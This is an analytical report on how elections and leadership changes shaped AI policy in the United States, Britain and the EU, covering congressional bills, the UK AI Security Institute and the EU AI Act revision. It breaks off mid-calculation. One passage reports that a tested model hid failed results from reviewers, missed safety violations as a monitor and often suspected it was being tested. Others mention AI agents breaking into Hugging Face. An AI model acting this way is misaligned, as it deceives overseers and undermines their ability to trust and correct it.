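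Their record in the March primaries was mixed. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In North Carolina, a group allied with Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger. These results are weak evidence that the spending changed the outcomes, because donors often choose candidates who were already likely to win and other groups usually spend in the same races.

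A 2018 review of 49 field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman gives a better reason for doubt. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no persuasive effect, on average, in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. AI money is therefore more likely to have decided a few nominations than the result in November. It can also influence politicians without changing any votes. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, mostly on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, perhaps for other reasons, but other members of Congress noticed the spending.

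Data centres probably gave voters a more direct reason to care about AI, because voters live near them and pay electricity bills. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator with about 60% of the vote, after a campaign about power bills in which data centres were a major issue. But Georgians were also paying for two nuclear reactors that had gone far over budget, so even there it is hard to tell how many people changed their vote because of data centres.

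Showing that AI changed votes nationally is even harder. The president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, and in 2026 voters were also considering the war with Iran and the cost of living. Worry about AI doesn't divide the parties much either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. An issue can change votes only if voters see a difference between the candidates on it, and many candidates from both parties promised some kind of safeguard.

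Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing voting in precincts near new data centres with voting in similar precincts elsewhere, before and after construction. This comparison would not capture the effect of worries about rogue agents or jobs, because voters with those worries live everywhere.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

From January 2027 Democrats will choose every committee chair, and the chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They could demand the unpublished framework for reviewing models, or ask Commerce Department officials why they took Fable 5 off the market. Enforcing a subpoena is slow when an administration resists. House Democrats subpoenaed Trump's former lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019 and didn't question him until June 2021. Private companies usually comply sooner, because a long fight with Congress worries their investors.

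Congress also controls the budget. It could give CAISI more staff or bar the administration from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump can veto a spending bill, but he needs one to keep the government running, so Democrats can bargain over what goes into it. They can also refuse to confirm his nominees, including any new commerce secretary, though he can often fill a post for months with an acting official.

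Democrats can't pass an AI law over Trump's objection without many Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. That is 290 votes in a full House, and Democrats have 258 seats, so they are 32 short. Seven of the 26 founders of a bipartisan House caucus on AI are Republicans. If all seven were still in the House and voted to override, Democrats would still need 25 more votes. In the Senate, they would need 67 votes to override a veto and 60 to end debate on most bills. If they have 51 seats, the fewest that would give them control while Vance breaks ties, they would need 16 Republicans to override a veto and nine to end debate.

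These numbers matter less if Trump wants a law. He might accept one that gave his officials clear authority for what they already do, or one attached to the annual defence bill. Congress wrote his 2019 AI initiative into law that way, overriding his veto of that year's bill.

### Three bills

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

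| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Developer obtains a licence | No binding federal standards |
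| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Developers would be liable when their models harmed outsiders through actions the developers never intended. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require humans to oversee AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. If passed, the act would be one of the few laws anywhere to deliberately control the speed of AI development.

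Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

The MONITOR Act would make the current practice law and create a legal process for the approvals that officials now negotiate in private. The FRONTIER Act has lost Republican support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill with Trahan in July, and it required audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that four other members from both parties also sponsored it. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in December, but he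 had not sponsored her revised version.

The treatment of state laws changed the most. Trahan and Obernolte had taken the July bill from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden many state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, partly because different people wrote them. But Trahan worked on both the earlier draft and the latest FRONTIER Act, and between the two her party won the House. She had less need to agree to override state laws in return for Republican support, so the election had probably begun to affect legislation before any new member took a seat. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline on 19 November, just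 over two weeks after the vote (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

### Incidents or fear of the voters?

Elections can change policy even when nobody loses office, because leaders may change course out of fear of the next vote. Political scientists call this anticipation. *Dynamic Representation* (1995), by James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson, compared American public opinion with the decisions of Congress and presidents over several decades. It found that policy followed opinion partly because voters replaced politicians and partly because politicians adjusted before voters could replace them. A study of leadership changes alone would miss the second effect.

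Trump had reason to worry about the midterms even though the Constitution bars him from a third term. In January 2026 he told House Republicans that he would be impeached if they lost. He signed the accord with famous executives five weeks before the vote, and it set no deadlines for companies before the election. This is what we might expect from a president who wanted to look active without upsetting his supporters in the industry.

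The rest of the timing fits the incidents better than the election. Americans were already worried about AI in 2025, when the administration was revoking safety rules, so public opinion alone didn't move it. Officials changed their approach within weeks of the Mythos announcement, seven months before the election. Trump then gave in to the industry and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, although voters would probably have accepted 90. The accord's promise that models won't enter other systems in unintended ways closely matches what had gone wrong that summer. Hawley and Blumenthal, who were pressing for a vote, didn't face re-election until 2030 and 2028, and both had wanted AI regulation since 2023.

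The two explanations can also work together. An attack by AI agents is more embarrassing for a president shortly before an election, and politicians who fear the voters need an event to react to. Some have been open about their electoral motives. Hashim and colleagues point to an article in which Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028.

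White House memos and private polls from August and September would be the best evidence of whether the election or the incidents mattered more. If officials drafted the accord after seeing bad polling on AI, anticipation of the election would look more important, whereas a draft from the week after the Hugging Face attack would point to the incident. House Republicans' behaviour is easier to check. If they feared the voters, those in close races should have moved towards regulation sooner than those in safe seats, but if the incidents persuaded them, both groups should have moved at about the same time. Researchers could also look at governments that learned of the same incidents but had no election that autumn.

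The administration's conduct after the vote is limited evidence of whether electoral pressure drove its policy. Officials set firmer deadlines in December, when there were no midterm votes left to win. But by then they expected Democratic committee chairs to question them from January, and a list of dated commitments would help them answer.

On present evidence, the administration acted in 2026 mainly because of the incidents and Mythos, and fear of the election may partly explain the timing. Neither explains why it chose a voluntary accord. Biden had made developers report their safety tests after much less alarming events, and Harris would probably have responded to an attack by 700 agents with compulsory measures. Trump had much the same legal powers but let the companies hire their own auditors.

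## How three British prime ministers changed AI policy

A British prime minister with a majority faces fewer obstacles than an American president. The government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, the House of Lords can delay most bills but rarely stop them, and courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. If institutions are the main limit on new leaders, a change of leader should alter AI policy more in Britain than in the United States.

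Power has changed hands in Britain in two ways. In July 2024 an election replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives with Keir Starmer's Labour Party. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer, but Labour retained its majority and many of the same people kept working on AI.

### Sunak's summit and the safety institute

In 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

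Sunak was responsible for much of this. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs called him the "driving force" behind the summit in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Another prime minister would probably have set up some kind of testing body, because ChatGPT had alarmed many governments and the United States announced its own institute the same week. But no other leader was planning a summit, and Sunak's government had already given £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute.

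Sunak didn't make any of it compulsory. Developers could refuse the institute access to a model, and he said he would not rush to regulate them.

### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The party then won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. The Tony Blair Institute wrote in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that the government was drafting the bill. But Starmer left office without introducing a bill in Parliament, and the companies' commitments stayed voluntary, as the campaign group ControlAI complained.

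Labour failed to pass the law it had promised because Starmer's ministers put other things first. They wanted American investment and feared American tariffs, and a law aimed at American companies looked riskier after Trump's victory. Parliament wasn't the obstacle, since Labour had the votes and by convention the Lords doesn't block a bill that the winning party promised in its manifesto. The Conservatives had promised no such law, so on the subject where the two parties differed most, the election changed the government's announcements but not its actions.

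In February 2025 Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would concentrate on national security and crime, and would have a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

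The new name changed less than critics feared. Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute also kept growing, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, to more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026. Trump's commerce secretary dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name four months after Kyle did. Because a Labour government and a Republican one made the same change so close together, a shared political mood explains it better than either leader's convictions.

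### Ten months without a supercomputer

Few university researchers can afford to rent thousands of AI chips, so governments buy some for them. Sunak's government had promised three sets of machines, but Starmer's government shelved two of them on 2 August 2024, four weeks after the election.

| Public computing project | Sunak's promise | Decision in August 2024 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
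| Supercomputer at Edinburgh | £800m | Shelved | Up to £750m promised in June 2025 |
| AI machines at Bristol and Cambridge | £300m | Kept | Bristol machine opened in July 2025 |
| More machines for AI researchers | £500m | Shelved | About £1bn promised in June 2025 |

Labour said the Conservatives had announced the £1.3 billion without setting the money aside. Sunak would have had to find the money too, but his party's manifesto promised more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters. He would probably have gone ahead with at least part of the plan. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for its machine.

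Just over ten months passed before Labour restored the Edinburgh project, and the new promises were worth about £450 million more than the ones it had shelved. For most scientists, such as climate modellers, a machine that arrives ten months late is still nearly as useful. AI researchers lose more. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the computing power used to train frontier models multiplies in ten months by

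5^(10/12) ≈ 3.8.

Relative to the frontier, a machine of fixed size would therefore be only about a quarter as large as it would have been on the original date. The real delay is probably longer than ten months, because officials had to restart work with suppliers.

None of this had much effect on how fast the leading models improved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent the equivalent of £1.3 billion about every two days in 2025, and nobody planned to train a frontier model at Edinburgh. The decision did affect which British researchers could run large experiments, and when. A new government can also easily get credit for the last one's work. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, opened a year into Starmer's term, but Sunak's government had paid for it.

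By its last weeks, Starmer's government was spending far more on AI than it had first planned. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the Lords in the debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware.

### Burnham's first week

Before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe asked around for *Andy Burnham's AI Question* and found that Burnham and his team didn't see AI as a priority in itself. But within days of taking office on 20 July, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023.

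*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Burnham's government divided work on AI among three departments. The AI Security Institute and a taskforce on AI moved to a new department at the centre of government, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. The business department took over the adoption of AI and frontier technologies, and the culture department got the unit that builds AI tools for public services. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, gained the right to attend cabinet but not full membership. Ball doubted that Narayan would oversee much of this work from day to day.

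The decision was plainly Burnham's own, since nobody had forced him to break up the department and he did it too soon for the summer's AI incidents to have been the reason. Carrying it out was slow. One consultant told Ball he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. On 11 September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that month that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

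So far, most of this is reorganisation. The institute kept the same tasks after the move and still had no legal powers. Its new position may have given it a quicker route to the prime minister, which would matter in November. But a worried director could probably have reached Starmer too, since his AI adviser, Jade Leung, was the institute's chief technology officer. Burnham kept her on, and in September she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

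### Burnham's change of mind

Burnham's AI policy changed in the autumn, two months after he took office. Members of Parliament had begun to press the government after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In mid-September a government spokesperson said ministers should not assume that the existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter (2026), in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*). A week later Burnham said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He argued that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

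The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes security measures the government announced on 12 October. Officials would make wider use of AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand. They would plan for a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. They would also look at how to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Starmer's government had introduced in November 2025. Of these measures, only the expansion of the pilots was clearly more than a plan to study something.

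The strongest warning came from the AI Security Institute, whose directors sent Burnham a letter on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read parts of it to a committee of senior members of Parliament the next day, and one of them published the transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually do the work without any people, but they believed that, if nothing changed, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise it.

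*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of their evidence. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it checked, which is worrying if developers are going to rely on such models to supervise one another. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside the tests.

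Burnham told the committee that people in the AI companies had also asked for intervention. British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He thought AI had helped the attackers who had just forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. He said it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

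His response is set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. It would rest on four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
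- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The government had also put another £500 million into testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, including those of schools, hospitals and councils.

Events explain most of this better than Burnham's personality does, since he had treated AI as a secondary matter in July. Starmer's government had been heading the same way after Anthropic announced its hacking model Mythos in April. That month his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If Starmer had stayed in office, he would have received much the same advice from many of the same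 officials and prepared for the same G20 presidency. He might have been slower to make AI the centre of it, but it is hard to name a measure from October or November that he would clearly have refused.

### Compulsory testing

The incidents did not revive Labour's plan to make developers submit their models for testing before release. Burnham's ministers gave different impressions of what they wanted. On 8 October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

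On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law. The government had no power to demand access to a model, require evidence of safety before release, make developers report incidents or stop a deployment. The committee, which has a Labour majority, recommended filling all ten gaps.

On television on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it legislated alone. The plan had lasted through an election and a change of prime minister, but it lapsed under a government that had just warned of a "dangerous tipping point".

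Burnham's reorganisation may have contributed to this. The business secretary, who is responsible for attracting investment, now speaks for the government on a question the technology secretary used to handle. But Starmer's technology secretaries had two years to introduce the law and didn't, so the obstacle probably goes beyond which minister is responsible.

### Rules for companies based abroad

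Reynolds's warning is a version of the offset premise. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. The business committee accepts that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. In September, ministers had used a similar argument against an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI, saying that switching a model off in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). The argument is clearly right about models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones.

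It is less clear for models that companies sell through their own servers, because a company that leaves Britain loses its British customers. Suppose Britain provides 4% of a developer's revenue, and a compulsory test delays only the British launch by three weeks. Even if the developer sold nothing in Britain during those weeks, it would lose

4% × 3/52 ≈ 0.23%

of a year's revenue. Leaving Britain would cost it the whole 4%, or about 17 times as much. But if the law made the developer hold back the model everywhere until the test was over, the same three weeks could cost it nearly 6% of its revenue, and leaving would be cheaper. Britain could therefore probably enforce a short test for its own market. It has much less power to decide when the rest of the world gets a model.

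A developer might still refuse a short test because other countries could copy it, because the company fears for its secrets, or because its own government objects. The American export rules on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June applied to any foreign person, as S&P Global (2026) notes, so British customers could lose a model overnight without the British government deciding anything. According to the minister who spoke in the Lords, the institute had been able to examine Mythos, the predecessor of both models, and Fable before Anthropic released them, which few other organisations could do. That access hadn't given Britain any say in whether the models stayed available.

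Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access to this one (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models from then on (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, there were reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from the institute (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic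 could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic gave no public explanation. It may have wanted to save time, or it may have been following American wishes. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Trump's June order gives Washington first access to such models. The reason matters for the argument about compulsory testing, because a company that only wanted to save time would probably accept a British law rather than lose the market, while one under pressure from Washington might have to stay away.

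In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the withheld model. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, but no law let him demand access. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models again. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with developers and the US government, so Britain seems to have regained access by negotiating with both.

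### Influence through expertise

Supporters of the institute think it gives Britain more influence than its small AI industry would. tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the Bletchley summit and the early start are now benefiting Britain, because developers trust the institute to evaluate dangerous capabilities. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but says its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's evaluation of Mythos.

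Some evidence suggests that the tests change the models. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, the government said that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led developers to make changes before release. Ministers have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI gave a similar account in September 2025. It said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to fixes. Those fixes protect users in every country, so a British institution has had a small effect on safeguards worldwide without any legal power over the company.

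That influence depends on developers and the American government continuing to cooperate. A developer that wants its weaknesses found will welcome skilled testers, but it can keep them out when a launch is urgent or the results might be embarrassing, which is when testing would be most useful to the public. A law could partly fix this, but it would do little good without people who know how to test frontier models. Britain has such people largely because Sunak started hiring them in 2023. Burnham, from the rival party, told the committee in November that Sunak deserved credit for the institute, which he called a "global asset".

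## How European Union AI law fared after the 2024 elections

The European Union (EU) passed the kind of binding AI law that Labour promised in Britain but never introduced. All 27 national governments backed the EU's AI Act, as did 85% of the members of the European Parliament who voted on it. Voters then elected a new Parliament, eight weeks before the Act came into force. If passing a law protects a policy from a change of politicians, the AI Act should have been well protected.

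### Who makes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the text. Voters elect Parliament every five years, while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. Most laws need the support of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. The governments also nominate the Commission's president, whom Parliament can accept or reject.

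No single election can replace all the members of the EU's Parliament, Council and Commission. The June 2024 elections changed Parliament but not the Council, whose membership changes one country at a time as national governments change. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president since 2019, stayed for a second term, so any change in AI policy after 2024 happened under the same president.

### The AI Act

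The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Companies selling high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, but the binding rules stayed.

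Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, must also test it for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and the Council approved it in May. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

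### The liability proposal

In 2022 the Commission had also proposed a law to help people harmed by AI sue for damages. As the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains, the law would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have made it easier for victims to show that an AI system had caused the damage.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, just after Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris AI summit (Datta and Hartmann, 2025, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*). But *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor, since European countries have long struggled to agree on liability law. Vance may therefore have affected the timing of the withdrawal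 more than the result.

Some members of Parliament and national governments tried and failed to save the AI liability proposal, according to *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission could drop it without their consent because it had not yet been adopted. A separate law on defective products now covers software, but it doesn't help someone whose only loss is financial, such as a person wrongly refused a loan.

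### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission could not withdraw the AI Act in the same way. To change the Act, it had to propose an amending law, which it did on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The table compares the original Act with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) and the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

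| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2026 | Once standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | From August 2027 | Once standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Covered by the Act | No change | Moved to machinery safety law |
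| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it |
| Public register of systems that companies judge not to be high-risk after all | Required | Dropped | Kept, with less detail |
| Sexual images of people without their consent | No specific ban | No change | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the Council kept two duties that the Commission had wanted to remove and added a ban it hadn't proposed. The ban followed a scandal in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, digitally undressed people in photographs. But they also gave machine makers an exemption the Commission hadn't asked for. They replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates, so the high-risk rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

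The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

For some systems the postponement is effectively permanent. A high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its maker significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030, but a company selling hiring software to private employers has 16 more months to get a product exempted.

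### Two Parliaments, two votes

HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* show how each political group voted on the Act in March 2024 and on its revision in June 2026. The percentages leave out members who did not vote.

| Group | Members, 2024 | For the Act | Members, 2026 | For the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
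| European People's Party (centre-right) | 178 | 97% | 184 | 99% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 140 | 99% | 136 | 88% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 102 | 90% | 77 | 84% |
| Greens | 72 | 91% | 53 | 76% |
| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 68 | 64% | 81 | 17% |
| Identity and Democracy; since 2024 mostly Patriots for Europe (far right) | 59 | 77% | 85 | 26% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | – | – | 27 | 0% |
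| The Left | 37 | 14% | 45 | 20% |
| No group | 49 | 56% | 30 | 32% |

The revision passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The new Parliament was further to the right than the last, but most of the support came from the four centrist and green groups that had passed the Act. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the right mostly abstained because it wanted deeper cuts. The Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, although most Greens voted for the revision.

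A rough calculation suggests that the old Parliament would also have passed the revision. If each group had kept its size from before the 2024 elections but voted as it did in 2026, with Identity and Democracy voting as the Patriots did, about 491 of 705 members (70%) would have supported the revision, compared with the 65% who did in 2026.

This calculation leaves out any effect the election had on the bargaining. In 2024 the European People's Party and the groups to its right had 305 of 705 seats. By 2026 they had 377 of 718, a majority. They had already used their majority in November 2025 to weaken rules on companies' environmental reporting. Socialists who rejected a moderate revision of the AI Act therefore risked getting one that weakened the Act more.

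Nationality mattered too. In 2024, 65 of the 73 French members who voted supported the Act, but in 2026 only 7 of 73 supported the revision and 57 abstained. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that most French liberals and Socialists abstained, against their groups' line.

### Why policy moved when the president didn't

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late, and it is a good reason. The Act lets companies show that they comply by following detailed European standards. The Commission asked for these in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities to enforce the rules, so any Commission would have had trouble applying the high-risk rules on time. But missing standards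 don't explain why machinery got an exemption or why companies got a weaker duty to train their staff.

Those changes fit a wider push to reduce regulation. In September 2023 von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to report on Europe's competitiveness. In his report, published a year later, he called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year and criticised the burden of EU technology rules. In September 2025 he said the EU should pause the next stage of the high-risk rules. The report gave centrist politicians a respectable case for deregulation, but von der Leyen had commissioned it before the elections, so she was already worried about competitiveness.

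In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one within five months. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the amendments to both industry pressure and doubts that official guidance would be ready.

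The United States had leverage through trade. Parliament approved tariff concessions to it in the same June session as the AI revision, according to Fergurson and Sochacka (2026), in *Plenary round-up*. But American pressure doesn't explain the content of the revision very well. The rules on general-purpose models, which affect American developers most, stayed in place, though a revision written to please Washington would probably have loosened them first. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office also gained exclusive control over many systems built on such models and can inspect companies' premises.

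Changes of national government explain less of the push to delay the EU's AI rules than they seem to. Germany, France and Italy had all resisted binding rules on general-purpose models in 2023, when Germany still had a Social Democratic chancellor. Friedrich Merz became chancellor in May 2025 and, together with President Emmanuel Macron, asked for a delay that November. France had gone through several prime ministers since Macron called an early parliamentary election in response to the 2024 European results, but he remained president. Giorgia Meloni has led Italy since 2022.

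Nicolas Schmit, the Socialists' candidate to lead the Commission in 2024, would have faced the same missing standards and many of the same complaints, so he would probably have postponed the high-risk rules too. He might have fought harder for the liability law, since the Socialists were less keen on deregulation than von der Leyen's party. Henna Virkkunen replaced Thierry Breton, who had championed the Act, as the commissioner in charge of it, but she worked for the same president. Late standards seem to have caused the delay, and worry about Europe's economy seems to have caused most of the other changes. The election made it harder for the left to resist that worry.

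### Public money and machines

At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it. The EU was to provide or raise the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

The sums committed to specific machines were much smaller. By October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body had chosen 19 sites as AI factories, which give researchers and young companies access to a supercomputer and technical help. The three rounds of awards totaled roughly €2.5 billion in European and national money. Some sites already had machines, while others had to order them. No gigafactory had a confirmed site by January 2026, when governments changed the supercomputing body's rules to let it support gigafactories.

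Europe's most powerful public machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 at a cost of about €500 million. It has some 24,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% efficiency, the whole machine would need

10^25 / (24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 10^6 seconds,

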